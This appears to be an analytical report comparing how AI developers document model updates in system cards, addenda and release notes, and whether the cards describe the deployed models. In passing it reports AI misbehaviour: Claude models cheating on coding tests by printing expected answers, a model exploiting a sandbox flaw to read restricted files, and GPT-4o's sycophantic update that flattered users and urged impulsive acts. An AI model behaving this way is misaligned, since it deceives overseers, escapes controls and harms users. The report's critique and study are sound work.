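| Biology and chemistry, Critical threshold | Ran two of three tests; results were below the mark on both | Below Critical |
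| Cybersecurity | Tested near-final versions of the models | High, below Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Ran no tests, because Sol resembled the July version on several measures of intelligence | Below High |

OpenAI had a good reason to skip the third biology test. It considers the Critical threshold only if a model exceeds the mark on a majority of the three tests, and Sol had already fallen well short on two. When picking out the protein that binds to a target, Sol scored 5% against a mark of 30%. When designing DNA sequences, it beat a freely available tool 13% of the time, against a mark of 90%.

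The evidence on cybersecurity is a little weaker. OpenAI wrote that it had added no new training aimed at hacking between the versions it tested and those it released. It concluded that the new models were about as capable as the July ones, but its results from simulated company networks include no July scores. Sol broke into ten of the twelve networks on which it had a result, and Luna into eight of thirteen. OpenAI cautiously treated Luna as High even though it scored below the threshold on one of the main tests.

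The decision on AI self-improvement relies most heavily on the earlier model. The decision is probably right, since OpenAI made this version for everyday chat. OpenAI at least discloses that it skipped the tests and explains why.

### What the release notes leave out

OpenAI described the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant as an improvement in "response style and quality". It said the model would be easier to read, sound more natural in conversation and use fewer bullet points. The August card shows that the score on sexual content also rose with the May update, from 0.836 to 0.989, as did the score on gore, from 0.604 to 0.797. Customers would have had no reason to expect a change in safety from OpenAI's description.

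These changes were improvements, but readers wouldn't have learned about a change for the worse from the notes either. A developer who had built extra filters around the launch version might have been able to remove some of them, or found that the model now refused harmless requests.

There is no sign that OpenAI published a separate safety document for the May update. On 20 June, more than three weeks after the update, the card for GPT-5.5 Instant still had its original date and no change log. It is less clear whether OpenAI published one for the June update. The August card identifies that update by linking to ChatGPT's release notes of 24 June, though an addendum would have been the natural thing to link to if one existed. The June update produced the large improvement on self-harm, which OpenAI would presumably have been happy to publicise.

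The launch card also helps little in working out what changed. OpenAI originally gave GPT-5.5 Instant 0.703 on gore and 0.827 on hate. In August, it gave a model with the same label 0.604 and 1.000. The ten-point difference on gore is larger than the decline OpenAI considered significant in August. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because of such shifts.

Earlier updates show that a change of style can affect safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too eager to agree with users. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week. That version was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's monitoring detected more content flags. OpenAI found both problems after release.

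Other small updates came with equally little information. The release notes describe changes to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March without mentioning any safety tests. In January, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking could work on a problem at its "Extended" setting, and didn't fully restore the setting until 4 February. The notes are incomplete, with no entries for the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, all of which had safety documents. OpenAI may still have tested the safety of updates whose notes don't mention it.

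The August card has the opposite emphasis. It includes good news, such as a rise from 38 to 54 on a test of medical questions for clinicians since the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant (not the June version). But a parent can also learn from it that the new model handles questions about eating disorders better and long conversations about self-harm worse. A security team can learn that OpenAI treats the default model for free users as High in cybersecurity. None of this would fit in the usual release note, which covers changes such as tone and the use of bullet points.

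### Models that may have no document

The clearest complaint about a missing system card since GPT-5 concerns GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published a system card only for Thinking. The LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks. As far as the post's authors knew, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They considered GPT-5.2 Pro an earlier case, and later added that the problem went back at least to o3-pro in June 2025.

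OpenAI explained in its release notes that the full safety details for o3-pro were in o3's card because both used the same underlying model. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5's Pro version in the original GPT-5 card as a setting of GPT-5 Thinking. On this view, Pro doesn't need its own card because it isn't a separate model.

As with GPT-5.5 Pro, this is more convincing for everyday behaviour than for dangerous capabilities. In the few published comparisons, though, Pro scored close to the ordinary model. In the August card, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% on designing DNA sequences and GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%, both far below the 90% mark. On the protein test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. But these two tests of a later model can't show how GPT-5.4 Pro would have done at hacking.

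OpenAI partly fixed this a month later. The authors of the post had wanted actual tests of Pro, and the GPT-5.5 card includes some.

GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to classify because it replaced GPT-6 Sol after only seven days but was not a trivial update. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the new model gained four points on the testing firm's general index and twelve on Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model works with a computer's command line. That put it one point below GPT-6 Astra on the index. Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it matters how OpenAI assessed a cheaper model that scored nearly as high on the index.

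OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* has a section on deploying the model safely, but it is unclear whether the company published a separate safety document. On the day of the release, OpenAI added an appendix on its new always-on agents to the Astra card and recorded it in the change log, which has no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol.

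## How do Anthropic, xAI, Meta and others document updates?

Anthropic has moved from short addenda to full system cards, even for updates that raise the version number by only 0.1. xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 but had published one by late August. It has published cards for several later versions, though the Grok 4.5 card mainly covers capabilities. Meta now publishes separate cards for point releases. The big Chinese developers have tended to publish little about safety, but outsiders can download and test their models.

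### Anthropic's two addenda

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. That day it also published an addendum to the existing model card, covering both the upgraded Sonnet and a new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The upgrade was bigger than the unchanged name suggested, because the new Sonnet was the first Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The American and British AI safety institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't need stronger safeguards than the previous version.

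The addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, published with the model on 5 August 2025, is 22 pages long. Anthropic said it was so short partly because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 by either criterion in the company's safety policy, so the policy didn't require new tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran some anyway, to track progress and check its assumptions. It also expected the way it had built the model to preserve most of Opus 4's behaviour, so in the alignment tests it mainly looked for large, unexpected shifts.

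| Area | What Anthropic did for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Repeated the tests, in English only |
| Child safety and political bias | Repeated the tests, but gave no figures |
| Prompt injection and malicious coding | Repeated the tests, but gave no figures |
| Alignment | Ran an automated audit and a simulated blackmail scenario |
| Biological weapons | Ran automated tests only, with no expert red teaming or trials with people |
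| Automated AI research | Ran part of one internal test suite, and skipped a second suite and a staff survey |
| Hacking | Ran a subset of the tests |
| Testing by governments | Relied on the results for Opus 4 |

Anthropic saved effort mainly on tests that need people. That makes sense for a small update, because cheap automated tests can show whether the model has improved enough to justify an expensive trial. Relying on the old government tests is harder to defend, because outsiders may notice something the developer didn't think to look for.

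Even this reduced set of tests found differences that matter to customers. Opus 4.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.2% of harmful requests, down from 2.7% for Opus 4. In the alignment audit, an AI agent ran 290 extreme scenarios, such as a user trying to acquire nuclear weapons, producing 1,160 conversations with each model. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

Opus 4.1 was slightly worse than the previous model at avoiding shortcuts in programming, such as writing code that just prints the expected answer. On tasks that tend to provoke this behaviour, it cheated 12% of the time, up from 9%. The average across all the cheating tests didn't change, but Anthropic thought Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

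Dangerous capabilities barely changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, with 30 attempts at each challenge. The score on one long virology task rose slightly and the score on another fell. Opus 4.1 did worse on several AI research tasks. For example, its best speed-up of a piece of code was 58-fold, compared with 73-fold for Opus 4. These results are better evidence that the update was minor than the policy's criteria, which outsiders can't check.

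### Full cards for small steps

Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it publishes a card "alongside each model release". It may still skip expensive work, such as uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task), if the model doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities and the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Small updates may therefore get less testing, but readers no longer have to combine an addendum with an older card.

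| Model | Date of full card | Anthropic's description of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 that doesn't advance the company's frontier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Upgrade to Opus 4.8, not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Most capable model so far |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Upgrade to Opus 5 that matches or beats Fable 5.1 on many tests |
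| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 11 November 2026 | Upgrade released on 9 November, better at coding, reasoning and vision |

Full cards vary in length and content. The Fable 5.1 card has about 210 pages, a third fewer than the Fable 5 card. The Fable 5 card had separate sections on how well the model follows Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on whether the model refuses to help with AI safety research. The table of contents of the 5.1 card lists neither section. It also lists no sections named after the UK's AI Security Institute, which had four in the Fable 5 card. The institute has a section again in the Fable 5.2 card, judging by the outline in Mowshowitz's review.

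For Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated the kinds of tests with human participants that it had skipped for Opus 4.1. Experts in biological and chemical weapons tried to plan attacks with the model's help, mostly using an earlier version without safety training. The biology experts who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Fable 5.1 as equally or less useful. In another exercise, biologists had to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and seven of the nine participants thought this would have been impossible without the model. The model was clearly a substantial help with biology, but these tests gave little sign that the update had made it much more helpful.

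Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 had got worse in several respects. It gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was more likely to state a falsehood when its system prompt contained instructions to do so. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic considered the incident minor but reported it.

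Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", largely because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about its earlier judgments. A card can therefore become outdated even if the model it describes never changes. Anthropic deals with this partly through its risk reports, each of which covers all of its models.

Anthropic also updated its test of virology knowledge to work with newer models' reasoning settings, and it avoided a misleading comparison by running the new version on older models too. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, slightly above Mythos 5's old score but slightly below its new one. Anthropic doesn't think any of these differences are meaningful.

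Anthropic often compares Opus models with a stronger model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to be very low risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI used a similar argument to defend not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, but Anthropic tested Opus 5's behaviour and published the results.

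Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasised that the model had the best scores yet on the company's automated alignment audit. In the system card, Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it had evaluated as a coding and computer-use agent. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards that customers get, so the finished product should be harder to misuse. A business planning to use Opus 5.5 as an agent would still want to know both results.

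METR used five tasks over ten business days to test whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It posted its summary on the day the system card came out (METR, 2026). METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR did not check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds or whether it was aligned. Still, this was more new outside testing than Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.1.

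A version number doesn't show how much testing an update needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 70.6% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5, released three months earlier. Sonnet 5.5 was also about as good at hacking as Opus 5, so Anthropic launched it with cybersecurity safeguards that no earlier Sonnet model had.

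Small steps can also make it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, without explaining what result would have changed its decision. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the biology teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't reached the threshold for novel weapons.

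Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about automated AI research. One sign Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. A few days before the review, METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Because that estimate is so close to double, how Anthropic measures the speed-up matters a great deal, and the decision can't be based on the update being small.

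### How Anthropic corrects its cards

Anthropic puts dated change logs at the front of its cards, and some of the corrections are important. The original Claude 4 card gave Opus 4 a cheating rate of 5% on impossible programming tasks when the instructions told it not to cheat. While preparing the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic discovered the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%, so if Anthropic had reused the old number, the update would have appeared to cheat more than three times as often as Opus 4.

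Anthropic put the correct figure in a footnote to the addendum on 5 August 2025 but, according to the Claude 4 card's change log, didn't fix that card until 2 September. For four weeks, anyone who read only the main card saw a much better score for Opus 4 than the correct one. A drawback of addenda is that a correction can end up in a document about a different model.

Another error made a model look more dangerous. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card rated the model's alignment risk as "low", although the detailed section rated it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publication. In September, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" for Fable 5.1, so someone who remembered the uncorrected summary would have thought that the rating hadn't changed.

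Some corrections concern how Anthropic trained or tested a model rather than the results. Anthropic had written that it trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It then disclosed that the training data had also included part of the public test set, though the reported scores came from separate problems. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Without a log of corrections, few readers would have noticed that the evidence for the monitoring was weaker than it first seemed.

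### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the date given in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. It published no safety document with the model. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI.

Grok 4's lack of a model card was especially badly timed because Grok had just posted antisemitic messages on X, which xAI blamed on Grok's instructions. Willison (2025) noted the missing card and wrote that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a change of system prompt could fully explain the behaviour, since other companies' models don't become racist after a small change to their instructions. A card with results for Grok under different system prompts could have helped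 to settle whether he was right.

Researchers at rival companies also objected. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices, but said they at least did some safety testing before a release and documented it. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card only three months earlier, but that doesn't invalidate the criticism of Grok 4, which was a much more advanced model for its time.

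Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results and could have published at least a summary of them. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the model's architecture, training methods and training data among the other details that xAI hadn't disclosed.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. That is the date of its last update, so there may have been an earlier version. xAI described two main categories of risk in the card, malicious use and loss of control over the model. It also claimed state-of-the-art results and wrote that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". xAI therefore couldn't have used OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1. It couldn't have used Google's excuse either, because Grok 4 wasn't labelled experimental.

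### Later versions of Grok

xAI has been more consistent since then. It published a card for Grok 4 Fast, and one for Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, the day it announced that model. In the 4.1 card, xAI (2025) described input filters that block certain requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The card for Grok 4.20, by xAI (2026), dates from 7 April. It explains that xAI trained the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, and then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to improve its judgment of when to refuse.

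In both cards, xAI reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card. The tested model receives a single request that breaks xAI's safety policy, and another model judges whether the tested model helped or refused. Using the same test makes versions easier to compare, which is difficult with OpenAI's cards. But a fixed test becomes less informative once every new model does well on it, and single requests can miss problems that appear only in longer conversations, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

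Publishing a card also doesn't stop a developer from automatically replacing the model it describes. On 15 May 2026, xAI retired the original Grok 4 and redirected its identifier to Grok 4.3, according to systems-analysis.ru. Software that still requested "grok-4-0709" would then get Grok 4.3, which the August 2025 card didn't describe.

xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, changed the emphasis with Grok 4.5. xAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. A customer choosing a model needs this information, but it is what a launch post normally provides. There are also two slightly different files of the Grok 4.5 card on xAI's servers, so readers can't be sure that they have all seen the same text.

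The Grok 4.6 card is clearer about which model xAI tested. Unless otherwise noted, its results come from the final version that xAI deployed. xAI also promised never to "silently downgrade intelligence" or fall back to other models, both of which Anthropic had done with Fable 5 in June 2026. The promise helps developers who need predictable results, but it also rules out one way of handling a dangerous request without refusing it.

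### Meta

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a short model card. The card described how Meta had tested for weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, but contained few results that readers could compare with other models' results. It had much more detail on ordinary benchmarks and the computing used for training.

Meta's newer Muse models have separate cards for minor versions. The *Model Cards* index from Free Systems, a project that turns model cards into trading cards, lists Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer from August 2026 and Muse Spark 1.3 from September. Meta wrote a new card for a 0.1 version step after about a month, which is similar to what Anthropic does and more than Meta's safety framework requires. The smaller developers in the index differ in how they treat related models. Thinking Machines, for example, has separate entries for Inkling and Inkling-Small.

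### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Three leading Chinese developers often put the date in an updated model's name. Users can then tell from the name which snapshot they have, which they can't do with GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the version of R1 from 28 May 2025. Alibaba added "2507" to the names of its updated Qwen3 models from July 2025, and Moonshot AI added "0905" to the name of its September update of Kimi K2.

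The pages that accompanied these updates mostly covered benchmark scores and how to run the models, with little or nothing about dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek published a substantial safety evaluation of the original R1 in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, about eight months after the model's release. It had already updated R1 by then. The Free Systems index includes a card for Kimi K3 from July 2026 and one for DeepSeek V4-Pro from August 2026. It has none from Alibaba, but it contains only 28 cards and is far from complete.

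Because these companies release many of their models' weights, outsiders can fill some of the gaps. They can download two versions, run both through the same tests and publish the differences. They can also keep the old version after the developer stops offering it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A customer could learn much more about the update's safety from the center's report than from DeepSeek's own page.

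But open weights don't show outsiders which safety tests the developer ran before the release, what it found or why it decided to go ahead. Testing downloaded weights also doesn't test the filters in the company's own app. Good tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons need experts and money, and nobody is required to run them for every update.

Open weights also make testing before release more important. Anthropic could replace Fable 5's safeguard within two days because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If a developer finds a serious problem in weights that people have already downloaded, it can publish a better version, but it can't withdraw the old one. Users can also undo much of a model's safety training by training it further. A safety document for an open model should therefore cover what the model can do without its refusals, as Anthropic's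 tests of "helpful-only" versions do for Claude.

### How the developers compare

| Developer | Document for recent updates | How readers can compare versions | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full system card | Anthropic usually tests the old and new models together | None of more than two days |
| xAI | Model card, mainly about capabilities for Grok 4.5 | The same refusal test appears in several cards | Up to 42 days, for Grok 4 |
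| Meta | Separate cards for point releases | By reading the separate cards | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Mostly benchmarks and instructions in 2025; some cards in 2026 | Anyone can test both versions if the weights are open | About eight months, for DeepSeek R1's safety evaluation |

A missing card does the most harm when outsiders also have little access to the model. Researchers could test R1 in detail from the day of its release, although DeepSeek didn't publish its own safety results until months later. Grok 4 had no card and its weights were not public, so for up to six weeks outsiders could test it only through xAI's services.

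## Does the card describe the model people are using?

A system card does not always describe the model people are using, even if the developer publishes it on the day of release. OpenAI has tested an early copy of a model and released a later one, changed a model without changing its name, given two models the same name, and used results from one setting for a stronger setting. Most of these mismatches were small. The worst involved an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and is not known to have published any safety document for it.

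Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, partly because it updates ChatGPT often and discloses many of the mismatches itself.

### The early copy of o1

OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024 with a system card. In some of the card's results, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced. The analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), which was worse at following instructions than the released model.

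The affected results included those from the Preparedness tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that struggles to follow instructions fails tasks it could otherwise do, so the card probably understated o1's capabilities. Such failures can be very common. When METR tested o1 as an agent, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly.

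In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the mismatch unacceptable. Mowshowitz had drafted a review of the card before learning about the earlier checkpoint, and had refused to believe some of the scores. On 11 December Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later had received no substantive answer. Mowshowitz assumes that ordinary safety tests, such as those for jailbreaks, also used the earlier checkpoint. That may be wrong, since Roon's explanation was mainly about the Preparedness tests.

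Roon said OpenAI didn't redo the tests because it was developing models so quickly that it had to produce cards more often. Roon added that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. The LessWrong post *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* takes this to mean that the tests are annoying to run, so a rough approximation is good enough. It suggests designing tests that take so little effort that even sceptical researchers don't mind running them.

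Roon's argument works if a model is far below every threshold, because ruling out danger then doesn't require an exact score. OpenAI had rated o1 as medium risk for weapons and persuasion and low risk for hacking and autonomy. Even Mowshowitz would have been surprised if the released model had rated high in any area. But testing a weaker checkpoint gives only a lower bound on what the released model can do, and ruling out danger requires an upper bound. If a future model is close to a threshold, testing a weaker checkpoint could put it in the wrong category.

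Some gap between the tested model and the released one is hard to avoid, because outside testers need time and developers keep training until shortly before the release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the card came out. OpenAI wrote in the card that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. This is a good way to handle the problem, because it tells readers which results are approximate and that a check is planned.

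OpenAI now often states when a result comes from an earlier version of the model, as it did for the hacking tests in August 2026. xAI follows a simpler rule in its Grok 4.6 card, where all results come from the deployed version unless the card notes otherwise. OpenAI's descriptions could be more precise. It wrote that the American and British government institutes tested a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, but readers can't tell how much training came afterwards. The checkpoint's date and a sentence on what changed after it would be enough.

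### The GPT-4o that flattered its users

A card that is accurate on the day of release can become outdated when the developer retrains the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by the following spring. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

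By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode was short, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers and rewarding the better ones. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, so the problem may have appeared only when OpenAI combined them.

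The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive reaction from users. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec discourages it. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, while this model was harmful to people who had no bad intentions.

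There is no sign that the update had a safety document. OpenAI explained that it describes its safety tests in system cards "for big new launches", and that it had expected this update to be fairly subtle, which is also why it hadn't proactively announced it. In a release notes entry, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had become better at science and at deciding when to save memories, and that it was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations". OpenAI didn't mention the new reward in the entry.

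OpenAI had sometimes told users less than this. In its note on the 3 September 2024 update, it wrote only that it had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and that this version was better at using uploaded files and memory. Three weeks earlier, it had written that it would like to tell people exactly how the model's responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate this was still a research problem.

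OpenAI's failure was mainly in testing, so a safety document based on the existing tests wouldn't have prevented the problem and might have made the update look safe. But if OpenAI had published a short addendum describing the new reward and the testers' doubts, outsiders would have had a good chance of guessing what was wrong, because a model that learns from thumbs-up ratings might learn to flatter people.

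OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release. It also promised to announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", OpenAI wrote. It didn't promise to publish a system card for each update.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. It announces many small changes, including, in May 2025, a change to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images, but it has been less consistent about disclosing limitations. For a voice update in June 2025, it warned that users might hear lower audio quality and, rarely, sounds resembling adverts or gibberish. But its notes for the updates to ChatGPT's Instant models between February and May 2026 mention no weaknesses.

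OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its cards. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures compare GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o, so they don't measure how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

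### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

In August 2026, ChatGPT and Codex ran different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were covered by system cards, but readers had to know which card to read. OpenAI wrote that the new versions "are distinct from, and do not replace" the old ones. The July card still applied to Codex, and the August card applied to ordinary chats.

When OpenAI ran the same test on both versions, the results were usually close. For example, the July version handled 94.3% of the most serious biology requests safely, and the August version handled 95.4%, so someone who read the wrong card would not have been badly misled about biological weapons. But a ChatGPT user who read only the July card would have missed the decline on self-harm.

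A shared name also makes research on models harder to interpret. If a researcher reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave dangerous advice, readers need to know whether this happened in ChatGPT or Codex to look up the relevant results. They also need the date, since OpenAI may replace either version later.

OpenAI could easily put dates in its models' names, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have done. It already offers developers dated versions of some models, alongside names such as "chatgpt-4o-latest" that always refer to the newest version. A table in its December 2025 card also lists one model as "gpt-5-instant-oct3", after the 3 October update. If ChatGPT's menu showed a label like that, users could match their model to its card.

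### Test results borrowed for Pro

OpenAI didn't repeat most safety tests for GPT-5's Pro setting, which uses extra computing on each answer, because it treated the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies". It did run the biology tests, because the model was already near the High threshold in that area.

The results for GPT-5.5 suggest this was a sensible exception. The table shows the biology and chemistry tests for which OpenAI published scores for Pro in spring 2026 or later that year.

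| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level that OpenAI watches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert baseline |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A jump of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% in April, 90% by August |
| Picking out proteins that bind | 0.4% | 0% | 50% in April, 30% by August |

On biochemistry, GPT-5.5 was 1.35 points better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 8.29 points better. A reader who saw only the GPT-5.5 result would have missed most of the improvement, though neither figure was close to the level at which OpenAI would have investigated further.

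On the test of laboratory knowledge, Pro passed the expert baseline and GPT-5.5 didn't. The difference from the baseline was only about one question out of 60, and the result didn't change how OpenAI treated the model, because OpenAI already considered GPT-5.5 High in biology. But if a threshold decision had depended on this test, GPT-5.5 would have been a misleading proxy for Pro. OpenAI reported Pro's score in a sentence under the chart but left it out of the chart.

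For hacking, OpenAI ran Pro on a benchmark of flaws in web applications, where both settings did slightly better than earlier models. It skipped Pro on the "capture the flag" challenges because GPT-5.5 had already almost reached the maximum score, which is a good reason. The published results from the simulated company networks, where GPT-5.5 still failed one scenario in fifteen, don't include Pro.

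In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz thought that relying on the ordinary model was fine in most cases. The approach has improved since o1 pro. In December 2024, Mowshowitz could find no separate Preparedness results for that model. To assess its dangerous capabilities, readers had to start from an early checkpoint of o1 and guess how much further training and extra computing had changed them.

OpenAI could make the remaining proxies easier to judge by listing which settings it ran for every test. It should also test Pro whenever the ordinary model is close to a threshold, which was its reason for testing GPT-5 Pro on biology.

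### Old models with new scores

People often use system cards to check whether a new model is safer than the previous one. OpenAI helps by putting older models' scores next to the new model's, but an older model's scores can change from card to card. OpenAI explains that these scores come from the "latest versions" of the older models and "may vary slightly" from the values it published at launch.

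The variation is sometimes more than slight. The table shows three models' scores in the cards for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Each score is the share of answers to difficult requests that didn't break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better.

| Model and type of request | December card | March card | April card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, violence | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.877 |
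| GPT-5.2 Thinking, hate | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, non-violent crime | No separate score | 0.923 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, violence | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, non-violent crime | No separate score | 0.837 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, violence | Not yet released | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, non-violent crime | Not yet released | 1.000 | 1.000 |

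GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of bad answers about violence rose from 4.7% in the first card to 12.3% in the third, published in April. GPT-5.5's rate in the April card was 15.4% (a score of 0.846), about 3 points worse. Someone who compared that with GPT-5.2 Thinking's original rate would find a gap of almost 11 points and conclude that OpenAI's models had become much worse.

These shifts can also change a card's conclusions. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was significantly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on non-violent crime, with a lead of 7.7 points. In the new card, seven weeks later, the lead was 0.7 points, although GPT-5.4 Thinking's own score hadn't changed. OpenAI didn't comment on the smaller lead in that card.

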